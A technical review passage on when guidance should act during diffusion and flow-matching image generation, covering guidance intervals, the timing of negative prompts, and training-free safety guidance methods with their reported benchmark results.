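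They also don't carry over fully to text prompts. The sampler divides a shift in the predicted clean image by $1-t$ to turn it into a velocity, which multiplies the shift by 5 at $t = 0.8$. Ordinary guidance in a flow-matching model has the same factor. But as an image takes shape, the model's predictions with and without the prompt usually get closer together, whereas an example image stays different from the one being generated. Late guidance is therefore likely to do more damage with examples than with text prompts.

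### Variety, prompt match and image quality

Jin and colleagues compared several schedules on text prompts. Their own schedule raises the weight steadily to a peak in the middle and then lowers it. β-CFG also rises and falls. The table gives their results at a weight of 9 with a budget of 20 model evaluations. Lower is better for FID, and higher is better for the other metrics.

| Schedule | FID | ImageReward | Prompt match (CLIP) | Variety |
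|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 29.1 | 0.82 | 0.320 | 1.201 |
| Limited interval | 25.4 | 0.86 | 0.317 | 1.202 |
| Steady rise and fall | 28.5 | 1.05 | 0.319 | 1.231 |
| β-CFG | 28.3 | 1.02 | 0.318 | 1.239 |

A different schedule scores best on each measure. The advantage of varying the guidance over keeping it constant also depends on the guidance weight. At a weight of 3 with 10 evaluations, constant guidance had the best ImageReward score (0.89), compared with 0.86 for the steady rise and fall and 0.60 for the interval.

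Chen and colleagues ran a similar comparison on SDXL, with different results for the interval. At an average weight of about 7, the interval gave the most variety among images from one prompt, but the lowest prompt match and the worst FID, 25.5 compared with 25.1 for constant guidance. Jin and colleagues gave the schedules the same nominal weight, so the interval used less guidance in total. Chen and colleagues matched the average weight instead, so an interval covering half the steps needed a weight of 13 to average 7. An interval can look better or worse than constant guidance depending on which weight the comparison holds fixed.

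The schedule that Chen and colleagues learned had the best FID and prompt match in this group, by small margins. Their algorithm starts with no guidance, generates images, adjusts the weight at each step, and keeps the change only if a fresh set of images scores better. The score rewards a match with the prompt and penalises departures from the model's original distribution. On both ImageNet and SDXL, the resulting weights were low at high noise, higher in parts of the middle range, and above 1 at some low noise levels.

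They also give an example in which SDXL was prompted for four cups. With a constant guidance weight of 9, it turned an ambiguous dark patch into a fifth cup early on, and the later steps only sharpened it. With the learned schedule, the patch faded and four cups remained. This is only one example, but it shows that strong early guidance towards a prompt can make the image match that prompt less well.

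For models that take a class label, the evidence favours little or no guidance at high noise. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found this in three models, and the learned schedule for ImageNet has a similar shape. The best interval still depends on the measure. When Kynkäänniemi and colleagues replaced the FID classifier's features with those of DINOv2, the best interval for the largest model moved up to noise levels between 0.60 and 5.00, and the best guidance weight rose to 2.9.

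For text prompts, the evidence supports reducing early guidance more than removing it. A class label names one thing, while a prompt can specify several objects and their arrangement, much of which settles early. That may be why Esmati and colleagues got poor images without early guidance, but it doesn't explain why the interval looked good in SDXL, which also takes text. Nobody has tuned the interval's upper limit on SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 with the same prompts, image size and measures, so the disagreement about those models is unresolved.

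### Finding a window in practice

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues describe a search that avoids trying every pair of limits. It starts with the lower limit at zero, so that guidance stays on until the end, and varies only the upper limit. After finding the best upper limit, it raises the lower one until the results get worse. This order works because the lower limit has a weak and predictable effect. Repeatedly halving the range speeds up both searches, and scoring 5,000 images instead of the usual 50,000 means the first pass takes a tenth of the computation.

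On the 32-step SDXL schedule, good first candidates for the upper limit are 14.61, 9.3, 5.4 and 2.4, which leave the first 0, 5, 10 and 16 steps unguided. For a model like Stable Diffusion 3, the search should also include limits that leave only one or two steps unguided. The limits have to fall between steps so that the weight stays constant within each step.

The guidance weight also needs tuning, because guidance limited to an interval usually works best at a higher weight than constant guidance. On ImageNet, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that changing the weight gradually was no better than switching guidance on and off. With text prompts, Jin and colleagues got higher ImageReward scores from gradual changes, so both methods are worth trying for text prompts.

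Someone who moves a guidance window to another sampler should copy its noise levels rather than its step numbers. SDXL reaches a noise level of 5.42 after 31% of its steps, but a rectified-flow sampler with evenly spaced steps reaches that level after 16%. Starting guidance at 31% in the second sampler would leave nearly twice as many steps unguided before the window begins.

The measure should suit the purpose. With text prompts, FID should be paired with at least a prompt-match score, and also a variety score if users will generate several images from one prompt. In Stable Diffusion 3 at a weight of 7, Esmati and colleagues improved FID from 32.1 to 31.4 by turning guidance off for the last 16 of 40 steps, but the CLIP score for prompt match fell from 30.99 to 30.67. Anyone choosing the steps by FID alone would have turned guidance off early and missed the drop in prompt match.

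## When negative prompts take effect

A negative prompt works through the same subtraction as classifier-free guidance. An ordinary prompt can start shaping the image at the first step, but a negative prompt takes effect later because at first there is nothing to remove. Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured this delay in Stable Diffusion 2 in *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*. They found that a negative prompt changes less of the rest of the picture if it starts after the first few steps and stops halfway.

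### Where the delay comes from

The network processes the prompt and the negative prompt in separate runs on the same partial image, without exchanging information between them. The negative run can respond to what the prompt has added only at the next step, after the sampler has combined their predictions. If the prompt is "woman" and the negative prompt is "glasses", the first partial images contain no face, so the cross-attention for "glasses" cannot focus on one until the prompt has produced it.

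Ban and colleagues compared the timing of ordinary and negative prompts using attention maps from 30-step runs. Attention for "glasses" fell on a woman's head within the first four steps when the word was part of the ordinary prompt, but took until the eighth when it was the negative prompt. Attention for the negative prompt "rusty" likewise fell on a coin only after the coin had formed.

To put a number on the delay, they compared the attention $F$ that a word in the negative prompt receives with the attention for the most closely related word in the ordinary prompt, such as "woman" for "glasses". They added up the sizes of the attention maps over all layers $k$ at step $t$:

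$$r_t = \frac{\sum_k \lVert F^{(t)}_{k,\text{negative}}\rVert}{\sum_k \lVert F^{(t)}_{k,\text{positive}}\rVert}$$

The experiment used ten pairs of prompts and ten starting noises. For nouns, the ratio started near 1, peaked around step 5 and then fell. The paper attributes the fall to the object disappearing from the image. For adjectives, the ratio started below 1 and levelled off around step 10. The ratio shows when the network is processing the negative prompt, but not when that prompt can still change the result. It can also fall simply because attention to the ordinary prompt's word grows.

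### Deletion by cancellation

Ban and colleagues propose that a negative prompt deletes an object by cancelling it. Once the predictions for the positive and negative prompts both contain the object in the same place, subtracting the negative prediction removes it. To show what this requires, the table applies the guidance formula, with a weight of 7.5, to invented strengths of an object's pattern at one place in the predicted clean image.

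| Situation at this place | With the prompt | With the negative prompt | After guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object starts to form, negative prompt's attention is elsewhere | 0.10 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Negative prompt's attention has arrived | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Object is nearly finished | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Nothing is here, but the negative prompt predicts the object | 0 | 0.20 | −1.30 |

To cancel the object exactly at this weight, the negative prompt's prediction must contain it about 15% more strongly than the ordinary prediction does. That is plausible while the partial image is still ambiguous, because the prompt's wording still affects the prediction. Once the object is obvious, both runs predict it equally strongly, so the formula leaves it in place at any weight.

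Ban and colleagues' examples fit this account. In one run, the negative prompt's attention reached a potted plant between steps 4 and 7, and the plant disappeared. In another, it reached the plant at step 8, when the plant was almost complete, and only small details changed. These are selected images, and the researchers didn't manipulate the attention directly, so the examples support the cancellation account but don't prove it.

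### Reverse activation

Using a negative prompt only at the start can add the thing it was meant to exclude, an effect Ban and colleagues call reverse activation. They generated a portrait that had no glasses, then repeated it with "glasses" as the negative prompt for the first three steps, and the new portrait had glasses.

In their explanation, subtracting an object's pattern on a plain background leaves the object's outline, just as adding it does (see the last row of the table). The model then tends to turn the outline into a real object, which they call the inducing effect. The negative prompt suppresses this tendency while it stays on. If it is switched off after a few steps, the tendency persists and the object appears. They call this persistence the momentum effect.

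The measurements are weak evidence for both effects. The evidence for the inducing effect is that the prediction made with the ordinary prompt had a larger projection onto the one made with the negative prompt when the negative prompt was in use. But early in generation both predictions consist mostly of the noise present in the partial image, so the projection doesn't isolate the direction of the object. Subtracting the prediction for an empty prompt first would have isolated it. The evidence for the momentum effect is that predictions at successive steps had a cosine similarity of up to 99.5%. But a sampler such as DDIM puts the predicted noise back into the partial image at every step, so successive predictions would be very similar even if no push persisted.

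A simpler possibility is that the glasses appear by chance, since any change to the first three steps can alter the layout, and some of the altered portraits will have glasses. Ban and colleagues give two examples of reverse activation but don't report how often it occurs. A better test would also use an unrelated negative prompt for the same three steps and compare how often glasses appear with each prompt.

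An experiment on FLUX gives some support to the idea of an imprint. Ko, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation*, subtract the negative prompt's contribution inside the attention layers, where both prompts normally share the same image features. When they gave the negative prompt its own image features, it no longer lined up with the picture, and the results contained distortions shaped like a handbag and a lamppost. Subtracting an object in the wrong place can thus leave its shape behind, though this experiment didn't involve switching the negative prompt off early.

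### A window in the middle

Ban and colleagues also varied the step at which the negative prompt began and counted how many consecutive steps it needed to remove the object. In one example, it needed about ten steps when it began at step 1 but only about four when it began at step 6. Both runs therefore removed the object by around step 9 or 10, and the first five steps of the longer run contributed almost nothing. When the prompt began at about step 11 or later, it could not remove the object, however many steps it was applied for. This test is better evidence for a window than the attention ratio because it changes the intervention and checks the image.

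They chose steps 5 to 15 of 30. If the steps are evenly spaced over Stable Diffusion's usual schedule, the noise level falls from about 6 to about 1.6 in this window.

A larger test used 1,000 captions from each of six datasets, with five images generated per caption. GPT-4V, a vision-language model, listed the objects in the images. Each image was then generated again with one of those objects as the negative prompt, applied either throughout generation or only during the window. GPT-4V judged the results, and people judged a further set.

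| Judge | Object removed, all steps | Object removed, steps 5–15 | Window result closer to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 63.5% | 54.2% | 82.8% |
| People | 80.4% | 65.1% | 88.5% |

The paper's caption assigns the two removal rates the other way round, but the ratio it reports fits only this reading. Ban and colleagues describe the loss as minimal, but the share of failures in the human ratings rose from 20% to 35%. The window leaves out both the first and the last steps, so the comparison doesn't show which of them accounts for the loss.

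### Letting the partial image set the strength

A fixed window assumes that the unwanted object forms at about the same time in every image. Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models*, instead adjust the strength to how likely the partial image is to contain the unwanted concept $c$. Their target is the model's own distribution with the unwanted images taken out:

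$$p(x)\,\big(1 - p(c\mid x)\big)$$

A sampler follows the gradient of the logarithm of this expression. The gradient of $\log(1-p)$ is $-\frac{p}{1-p}\nabla\log p$, and by Bayes' rule $\nabla\log p(c\mid x)$ corresponds to the difference between the model's predictions with and without $c$. This gives

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon - \lambda_0\,\frac{p(c\mid x)}{1-p(c\mid x)}\,(\epsilon_c - \epsilon)$$

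where $\lambda_0$ sets the overall strength. The fraction is 0.01 when the chance of the concept is 1%, 1 when it is 50% and 9 when it is 90%. Ordinary negative guidance uses a constant in its place.

The earlier two-cluster example shows why this matters when one cluster is unwanted. The model's overall prediction is an average of the predictions for the two clusters, weighted by their probabilities. With $\lambda_0 = 1$, the formula therefore gives a push towards the wanted cluster of $p$ times the difference between the two predictions, while a constant weight of 1 gives a push of $1-p$ times that difference. The table gives these multipliers for a partial image at the centre of either cluster, with generation running from top to bottom.

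| Noising time | Unwanted cluster, constant | Unwanted cluster, dynamic | Wanted cluster, constant | Wanted cluster, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ln\lVert\mu\rVert + 2$ | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| $\ln\lVert\mu\rVert$ | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| $\ln\lVert\mu\rVert - 1$ | below 0.00001 | above 0.99999 | above 0.99999 | below 0.00001 |

Negative guidance with a constant weight weakens as an image moves toward the unwanted cluster, and it is strongest for images that would never have contained the concept. Koulischer and colleagues found the same failure in a one-dimensional simulation, where their method reproduced the intended distribution and the constant weight did not. They caution that the failure may be less severe for real images, and ordinary negative prompts do often remove objects.

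The method needs a running estimate of $p(c\mid x)$. At each step the model, with and without $c$, predicts where the partial image will land, at $m_c$ and $m$. The sampler adds fresh noise of variance $\sigma_t^2$, and the estimate changes according to where the image actually lands:

$$\log p_{\text{new}} = \log p_{\text{old}} - \frac{1}{2\sigma_t^2}\left(\lVert x - m_c\rVert^2 - \lVert x - m\rVert^2\right)$$

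If the squared distances are 4.0 and 4.2 and the variance is 0.1, the logarithm of the estimated chance rises by 1, so the chance grows by a factor of 2.7. In practice, Koulischer and colleagues shrink these changes to about a fifth of their size and add a slight upward bias. The estimate starts low, at 1% in most of their experiments, so the guidance is weak at first and grows only once the concept begins to form.

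They tested the method by removing one class at a time from models of handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). When they removed almost all of the forbidden class, the method preserved image quality and the balance of the other classes better than constant negative guidance or Safe Latent Diffusion, an earlier safety method. Safe Latent Diffusion gave better image quality when they allowed the class in about 3% of images, compared with 10% without guidance. Removing a class also changed how often the model produced others. In one run without the digit 0, it produced too few 2s and 5s, which look somewhat like 0, and too many 1s and 7s.

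The test on text prompts was much smaller, with five prompts in Stable Diffusion 2. For a British breakfast, the related negative prompt was "egg, sausage" and the unrelated one was "the view of a skyline". With unrelated negative prompts, the dynamic weight fell almost to zero and the images barely changed. Ordinary negative prompting still changed the images, and it removed all the people from one image of a medieval feast when the negative prompt was "kids playing football". With related prompts, the weight peaked at different times between prompts and even between runs of the same prompt, which is evidence against a single best window. But Koulischer and colleagues tuned the settings for each prompt and measured how much the images changed rather than whether the object had gone.

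Liao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Signed Rectified Flow*, bring a related idea to flow-matching models. They start with a distribution to promote, $\pi^+$, and one to suppress, $\pi^-$, and aim for $(1+\alpha)\pi^+ - \alpha\pi^-$. This expression can be negative, so it isn't a proper distribution, but it still defines a velocity:

$$v = v^+ + \frac{\alpha r}{(1+\alpha)-\alpha r}\,(v^+ - v^-), \qquad r = \frac{\pi^-(x)}{\pi^+(x)}$$

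The ratio $r$ measures how much better the partial image fits what should be absent than what should be present. With $\alpha = 1$, the weight is 0.05 at $r = 0.1$, 1 at $r = 1$ and 3 at $r = 1.5$, and it grows without limit as $r$ approaches 2. Liao and colleagues proved that, under some regularity conditions, an exact sampler never enters the region where the weight would be negative. Real samplers take finite steps and have to estimate $r$, so they lose this guarantee and cap the weight.

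At the start of generation, both distributions are the same noise, so $r$ is 1 and the weight in Signed Rectified Flow starts at $\alpha$, whereas the weight in Dynamic Negative Guidance usually starts near zero. Signed Rectified Flow therefore acts from the first step, then weakens if the image moves away from the unwanted concept. On ImageNet, with the model's prediction without a class label as the negative, how the weight changed during generation varied by class and starting noise.

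Liao and colleagues also tested the method on nudity in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They trained one small adapter on safe images and another on unsafe ones to supply the two velocities. The share of adversarial prompts that still produced nudity fell from 15.2% to 6.3%, with similar image quality. For ordinary negative prompts, they show only individual examples, from a transformer called Z-Image. In one, a paper crane over a lake remained but lost its folded-paper look.

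### Evidence from transformer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the measurements of the delay or of reverse activation on a current transformer model. *VSF* (2025), a paper on negative guidance in few-step models, lists only three studies of negative guidance that varies during generation: Ban and colleagues, Koulischer and colleagues, and the paper that introduced Safe Latent Diffusion. *VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting for Creative Generation* (2025) relies on Ban and colleagues' findings about the inducing and momentum effects, which it treats as a way to push images towards unusual designs.

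The same reason for the delay should apply to models without a U-Net, because the two runs still share only the partial image, but the step numbers will differ. In a 28-step rectified-flow sampler with evenly spaced steps, noise levels of 6 and 1.6 fall at about steps 4 and 11. A sampler that takes more of its steps at high noise reaches those levels later.

The closest evidence comes from video. In *Enhancing Physical Plausibility in Video Generation by Reasoning the Implausibility*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2025) have a language model describe a physically impossible version of each scene, such as a cold glass covered in droplets from the start, and use that description as the negative prompt. They argue that ordinary negative prompting acts late because the noise predictions for the ordinary and negative prompts hardly differ at first. Their method rescales the difference to a constant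 size from the first step and gives the negative prompt its own partial image, which the ordinary prompt can't influence.

Wan2.1, a transformer video model, scored an average of 0.40 for physical plausibility in its original form, 0.43 with the impossible descriptions but neither change to the guidance, and 0.50 with both changes. The score was 0.47 without the rescaling and 0.48 without the separate partial image. These gains are consistent with a delay, but Hao and colleagues derive the delay from equations rather than measuring it, and rescaling changes the strength of the guidance as well as its timing. A small early difference in predicted noise can also correspond to a large difference in the predicted clean image.

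Separating the two prompts improved results for Hao and colleagues, but Ko and colleagues got distortions when they did something similar. This is probably because an impossible version of a scene has the same objects in roughly the same places, whereas a negative prompt such as "handbag" doesn't describe the scene.

### Deleting an object and preventing a concept

When to apply a negative prompt depends on whether the user wants to delete an object from a picture they otherwise like or prevent a concept from appearing in any picture. To delete an object but preserve the composition, the user reuses the same prompt and starting noise. The first steps set the layout, so the user runs them without the negative prompt and turns it on when the object begins to form. In a 30-step run of Stable Diffusion 2, steps 5 to 15 are a reasonable first try.

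For prevention, there is no composition to protect, so a missed object is a much worse result than a changed layout. The human ratings collected by Ban and colleagues support using the negative prompt at every step, since the shorter window let through nearly twice as many objects. The reported cases of reverse activation arose when the negative prompt stopped early. If reverse activation is common, that is a reason not to switch the negative prompt off after a few steps, but not a reason to start it late.

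Ko and colleagues' method is designed to prevent unwanted content from appearing. It subtracts only the part of the negative prompt's attention output that is at right angles to the ordinary prompt's, so that it doesn't weaken what the two have in common. In FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the method starts at the third of 28 steps and stays on until the end. Their main experiments don't vary this starting point, so they don't show that skipping the first two steps is better than skipping none.

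Ko and colleagues tested their method on 200 prompts that tend to produce something unrequested, such as a bathtub in "a bathroom". In a study with 111 participants, people judged that 71% of its images matched the prompt and left out the unwanted object. The figure was 36% for ordinary negative prompting and 52% for generating the image first and then removing the object with an editing model, Qwen-Image-Edit. Editing models learn to preserve the structure of a picture, so they often fail when the object is part of that structure, such as a window in a room. Ko and colleagues still recommend editing for removing several things one after another, because their method has to generate a new image each time.

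## When safety guidance has to act

Safety guidance is meant to keep unsafe content out of every picture without changing the model's weights. Some methods start only after the image has begun to form, others act only at the start, and the one with the best reported results is active for most of the run. The methods also differ in strength and in what they push away from, so it is hard to tell how much of their success is due to timing.

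### The delayed start of Safe Latent Diffusion

Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, run the network three times per step: without a prompt, with the user's prompt, and with a fixed text $S$ that lists unwanted content such as violence, nudity and drug use. They combine the predictions as

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{without}} + w\,(\epsilon_{\text{with}} - \epsilon_{\text{without}} - \gamma), \qquad \gamma = m\,(\epsilon_S - \epsilon_{\text{without}})$$

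Without $\gamma$, this is ordinary classifier-free guidance. The multiplier $m$ has a separate value for every number in the latent. Where $\epsilon_{\text{with}} - \epsilon_S$ is below a threshold $\lambda$, $m$ is the size of that difference times a scale $s_S$, capped at 1. Elsewhere it is 0. (The printed formula has a maximum where the description of the cap requires a minimum.)

Suppose the difference at one position is 0.008. With a threshold of 0, the method doesn't correct that position. With a threshold of 0.025 and a scale of 2,000, the difference times the scale is 16, so the method caps $m$ at 1 and applies the full correction.

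Two more settings concern time. The warm-up is a number of initial steps during which the sampler doesn't apply $\gamma$. Schramowski and colleagues added it to preserve the composition, because a strong correction at the start could change the picture before its main parts exist. They recommend 5 to 20 warm-up steps, and never more than half the run. The other setting is momentum, which adds a running average $\nu$ of past corrections:

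$$\gamma_t = m\,(\epsilon_S - \epsilon_{\text{without}}) + s_m \nu_t, \qquad \nu_{t+1} = \beta_m \nu_t + (1-\beta_m)\gamma_t$$

The momentum average builds up during the warm-up, so it already adds to the correction when guidance begins. If the basic correction stays the same from step to step, a momentum scale $s_m$ of 0.5 eventually makes the total correction twice as large as the basic one.

Schramowski and colleagues tested the paper's four presets by generating ten images for each of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate content, then using two classifiers to evaluate the results. The noise levels in the table are calculated for 50 evenly spaced steps in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

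| Preset | Warm-up steps | Noise level at start of guidance | Scale $s_S$ | Threshold $\lambda$ | Momentum $s_m$ | Inappropriate images | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | – | – | – | – | – | 39% | 14.4 |
| Weak | 15 | 3.3 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 29% | 15.8 |
| Medium | 10 | 5.1 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 19% | 16.9 |
| Strong | 7 | 6.8 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 13% | 18.3 |
| Maximum | 0 | 14.6 | 5,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 9% | 18.8 |

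Each stronger preset also starts earlier, so the table can't show whether strength or timing reduced the number of inappropriate images. Separating the two effects would require testing every warm-up with every strength. The classifiers also wrongly flag harmless images at about the rate in the last row, so the maximum preset may leave few images that are really inappropriate.

The maximum preset's threshold and scale are so high that $m$ is 1 almost everywhere. Ignoring momentum, its guided prediction is then $\epsilon_{\text{without}} + w(\epsilon_{\text{with}} - \epsilon_S)$, which is nearly the same as the $\epsilon_S + w(\epsilon_{\text{with}} - \epsilon_S)$ that a plain negative prompt gives. Both act from the first step, yet the negative prompt left 18% of images inappropriate, twice as many as the maximum preset. Momentum probably accounts for most of this gap, since it can double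 the correction.

Koulischer and colleagues interpret the delay differently, as a way to aim the guidance at the stage when meaning forms. The noise levels are compatible with that. The three delayed presets start between 6.8 and 3.3, and Ban and colleagues turned on their negative prompts at about 6.

### Guidance that depends on words

*SAFREE* (2024) changes the prompt instead of the prediction. It finds the directions that unsafe concepts span in the text encoder's output and moves the prompt's vectors away from them. It also adjusts how many denoising steps use the filtered prompt. SAFREE reduced unsafe outputs by 48% in SDXL and 47% in Stable Diffusion 3. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) points out that SAFREE's analysis of the prompt stays fixed throughout sampling, so the number of filtered steps depends on the prompt and not on the image that is forming.

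Safe Latent Diffusion and SAFREE both work only if the model still responds to a text description of the unwanted content. *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Shin, Na and colleagues, 2025) tests them on versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 already fine-tuned to suppress violence or nudity. The fine-tuning method, DUO, has a setting $\beta$, and lower values change the model more. The table gives the share of test prompts whose image a detector judged safe.

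| Fine-tuning | Violence: alone | + Safe Latent Diffusion | + SAFREE | Nudity: alone | + Safe Latent Diffusion | + SAFREE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 250$ (strongest) | 61% | 56% | 54% | 90% | 95% | 94% |
| $\beta = 500$ | 75% | 77% | 79% | 93% | 94% | 84% |
| $\beta = 1000$ | 61% | 76% | 79% | 72% | 72% | 68% |
| $\beta = 2000$ (lightest) | 19% | 58% | 57% | 44% | 48% | 57% |

The title is too sweeping. Guidance usually helped little with nudity and sometimes did harm, but it tripled the share of safe images for violence on the most lightly edited model.

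According to Shin and colleagues, fine-tuning teaches the model to ignore the explicit words, although it can still generate the content. If the text $S$ no longer changes the prediction, $\epsilon_S$ equals $\epsilon_{\text{without}}$ and the basic correction in Safe Latent Diffusion is zero at every step, so changing the window in which it is applied has no effect.

To test this explanation, they replaced the words with a text vector that they had optimised until the edited model reproduced unsafe images. For nudity at $\beta = 1000$, the share of safe images rose from 72% to 99% with Safe Latent Diffusion and from 68% to 96% with SAFREE. The images also became less similar to the original model's. With Safe Latent Diffusion, similarity fell from 0.74 to 0.63, where 1 means identical.

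Filtering the training data doesn't seem to cause the same problem. Schramowski and colleagues found that their guidance still helped in Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had removed sexual images before training. The difference is probably that nobody had trained that model to ignore the words.

### Pushing away from unsafe images

A safeguard can also avoid words and use examples of what to avoid. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models*, introduced a method of this kind, Safe Denoiser. It divides everything the model could generate into safe and unsafe images. The predicted clean image is an average over both. If $p$ is the chance that the current partial image will turn out unsafe, then

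$$\hat x_{\text{all}} = (1-p)\,\hat x_{\text{safe}} + p\,\hat x_{\text{unsafe}}$$

and solving for the safe part gives

$$\hat x_{\text{safe}} = \hat x_{\text{all}} + \frac{p}{1-p}\,(\hat x_{\text{all}} - \hat x_{\text{unsafe}})$$

Suppose the chance is 20%, the overall average at some pixel is 0.4, and the unsafe average is 1.0. The weight is then 0.25, and the safe average is 0.4 + 0.25 × (0.4 − 1.0) = 0.25.

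This weight is the same as the one in Koulischer and colleagues' Dynamic Negative Guidance with an overall strength of 1. Instead of a negative prompt, Safe Denoiser uses a set of unsafe images (515 in the nudity tests) and weights each one by its closeness to the predicted clean image. Because it doesn't need the model to respond to unsafe words, it should still be able to steer generation away from unsafe images in a model with edited weights, though Shin and colleagues didn't test this.

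In the exact formula, the weight rises or falls with the danger and applies until the end of the run. In practice, Safe Denoiser acts only during the first 22% of the model's time scale, which is 11 of 50 steps, as the noise level falls from 14.6 to about 4.7. The stated reason is that early steps settle the coarse structure, while later ones refine details that matter less for safety. The medium preset of Safe Latent Diffusion starts at a noise level of about 5.1, so the two methods act in almost separate parts of the run.

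Kim, Kim and Park (2026), in *Safety-Guided Flow*, derive a similar push from a potential $E$, a function that is low near the unsafe images $y_1, \dots, y_N$ and rises with distance from them. The sampler moves the predicted clean image $\hat x$ uphill, in the direction

$$\nabla E = \frac{2Z}{b^2}\Big(\hat x - \sum_i w_i\, y_i\Big)$$

The weights $w_i$ add up to 1 and are largest for the closest unsafe images, $b$ sets how far the push reaches, and $Z$ is the average closeness to the whole set. For a single unsafe image, the push is strongest at distance $b$ and falls to about 5% of its peak at $3b$, so it hardly affects a picture that resembles none of the unsafe images.

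The potential includes Safe Denoiser as a special case, apart from a difference in guidance strength. It can also imitate Shielded Diffusion, which applies guidance only when the predicted clean image comes within a fixed radius of a protected image.

### The barrier argument for an early window

Kim and colleagues also try to prove that safety guidance should come early. They borrow a tool from robotics called a control barrier function, a function $h$ that is positive for safe states and negative for unsafe ones. Let $s$ be progress, $f$ the model's own velocity and $k(s)$ the strength of the guidance:

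$$\frac{dx}{ds} = f(s,x) + k(s)\,\nabla E(x)$$

They make two assumptions about partial images near the boundary between safe and unsafe. Guidance of strength 1 raises $h$ at a rate of at least $a$, and the model's own movement changes $h$ at a rate of at most $L|h|$. If $L$ is constant, their theorem states that $h$ reaches a chosen safety margin by progress $s_c$ whenever the following is at least as large as that margin:

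$$e^{L s_c}\,h(x_{\text{start}}) + a\int_0^{s_c} e^{L(s_c-u)}\,k(u)\,du$$

The exponential inside the integral is largest at the start. With $L = 2$ and $s_c = 0.4$, guidance at the first step counts 2.2 times as much as the same guidance at $s_c$, so a limited amount of guidance does the most good when applied early.

However, this doesn't follow from the assumptions as written. They limit how fast the model's own movement can change $h$, but not in which direction. If the model carries safe partial images back towards the boundary, an early push has less benefit and a later push has more effect. The formula is right if the model carries safe images further from the boundary, as it does in the two-cluster example with a deterministic sampler. The argument is reasonable where outcomes are already separating, but it doesn't prove that earlier is better everywhere.

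Kim and colleagues justify switching guidance off after $s_c$ by assuming that the model then keeps safe images safe without help. They consider this plausible because late steps make only fine changes. Because this is an assumption, the theorem doesn't establish whether unwanted content can still return, which someone choosing a stopping point needs to know.

### Tests that move the window

To test the theory, Kim and colleagues ran Safety-Guided Flow together with SAFREE on three sets of prompts that tend to produce nudity. They tried guidance windows that began at the first step and ended between 20% and 95% of the way through the time scale. They also moved a window of fixed length to later parts of the run. Attack success rates were lowest when guidance covered only the first 20% or 40% of the time scale. Rates rose when the window was longer or later, even when the researchers weakened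 the guidance in longer windows to keep the total constant.

Late guidance alone does badly, as one might expect. More surprisingly, extending early guidance makes the images less safe. Kim and colleagues suggest that prolonged guidance destabilises sampling and can leave images stuck near the unsafe region. In a two-dimensional simulation, stopping guidance halfway brought the samples slightly closer to the intended distribution, with an error of 0.94 compared with 1.01 for guidance throughout.

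Guidance strength is another possible reason. The window tests used a strength of 0.03, whereas the method's main results used 0.0015 over the first 40% of the time scale. Even the version of the tests that held total guidance constant applied ten times as much guidance as was used for the main results. Long windows may therefore be harmful mainly when guidance is very strong.

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 until it reproduced its training images, then used those images as the set to avoid. They measured the 95th percentile of similarity between generated and training images, where lower is better. They kept the strength of the safety guidance at 0.03 throughout.

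| Guidance ends at progress | Similarity to training images | FID | Prompt match (CLIP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.437 | 41.2 | 31.8 |
| 0.20 | 0.338 | 32.4 | 30.9 |
| 0.40 | 0.328 | 35.7 | 30.9 |
| 0.60 | 0.334 | 37.0 | 31.2 |
| 0.80 | 0.324 | 40.4 | 31.3 |
| 0.95 | 0.317 | 43.1 | 31.4 |

Guidance during the first fifth of the run achieved more than 80% of the largest reduction in copying and gave the best FID. (Elsewhere the paper gives 0.328 for the shortest window, which would make its share of the reduction even larger.) But the longest window reduced copying the most, so longer guidance here lowered image quality without making the safeguard less effective. When Stable Diffusion 3 was used to generate varied pictures of ImageNet classes, FID was 29.8 without guidance, 32.0 with guidance during the first 22% of the run and 37.3 with guidance throughout. These results better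 support stopping guidance early to protect image quality than to improve safety.

### Letting the current state decide

Decoupled Safety Control, published in October 2026, adds a correction to Safe Latent Diffusion or SAFREE and adjusts the form of that correction at every step. With Safe Latent Diffusion, it uses the three predictions the network has already made. The difference $\epsilon_{\text{with}} - \epsilon_S$ is its evidence about unsafe content, and $\epsilon_{\text{with}} - \epsilon_{\text{without}}$ gives the direction of the prompt's influence. The method measures how well each possible correction agrees with the evidence about unsafe content and how much it would interfere with the rest of the prompt. It then applies the correction in full, applies it after removing some of its overlap with the prompt, or uses only the original safeguard for that step.

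The release at the end is less responsive to the image than this suggests. If the method has chosen a correction at step $j$ of $T$, it multiplies that correction by $1-\rho$, where

$$\rho = \min\!\left(0.85,\ \frac{j - 0.72\,T}{0.28\,T}\right)$$

after 72% of the steps, and $\rho = 0$ before that. In a 50-step run, the correction stays at full strength until step 36, falls to half by step 43, and never drops below 15%. The current state can switch the correction off at any step, but the gradual release follows a clock. Another multiplier adjusts the strength, but with SAFREE it can only range from 0.94 to 1.22.

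The table compares attack success rates in Stable Diffusion 1.4 on three benchmarks. FID comes from ordinary captions.

| Safeguard | Ring-A-Bell (79 prompts) | UnlearnDiff (116) | MMA-Diffusion (1,000) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.797 | 0.809 | 0.962 | 25.0 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 0.481 | 0.629 | 0.881 | 36.5 |
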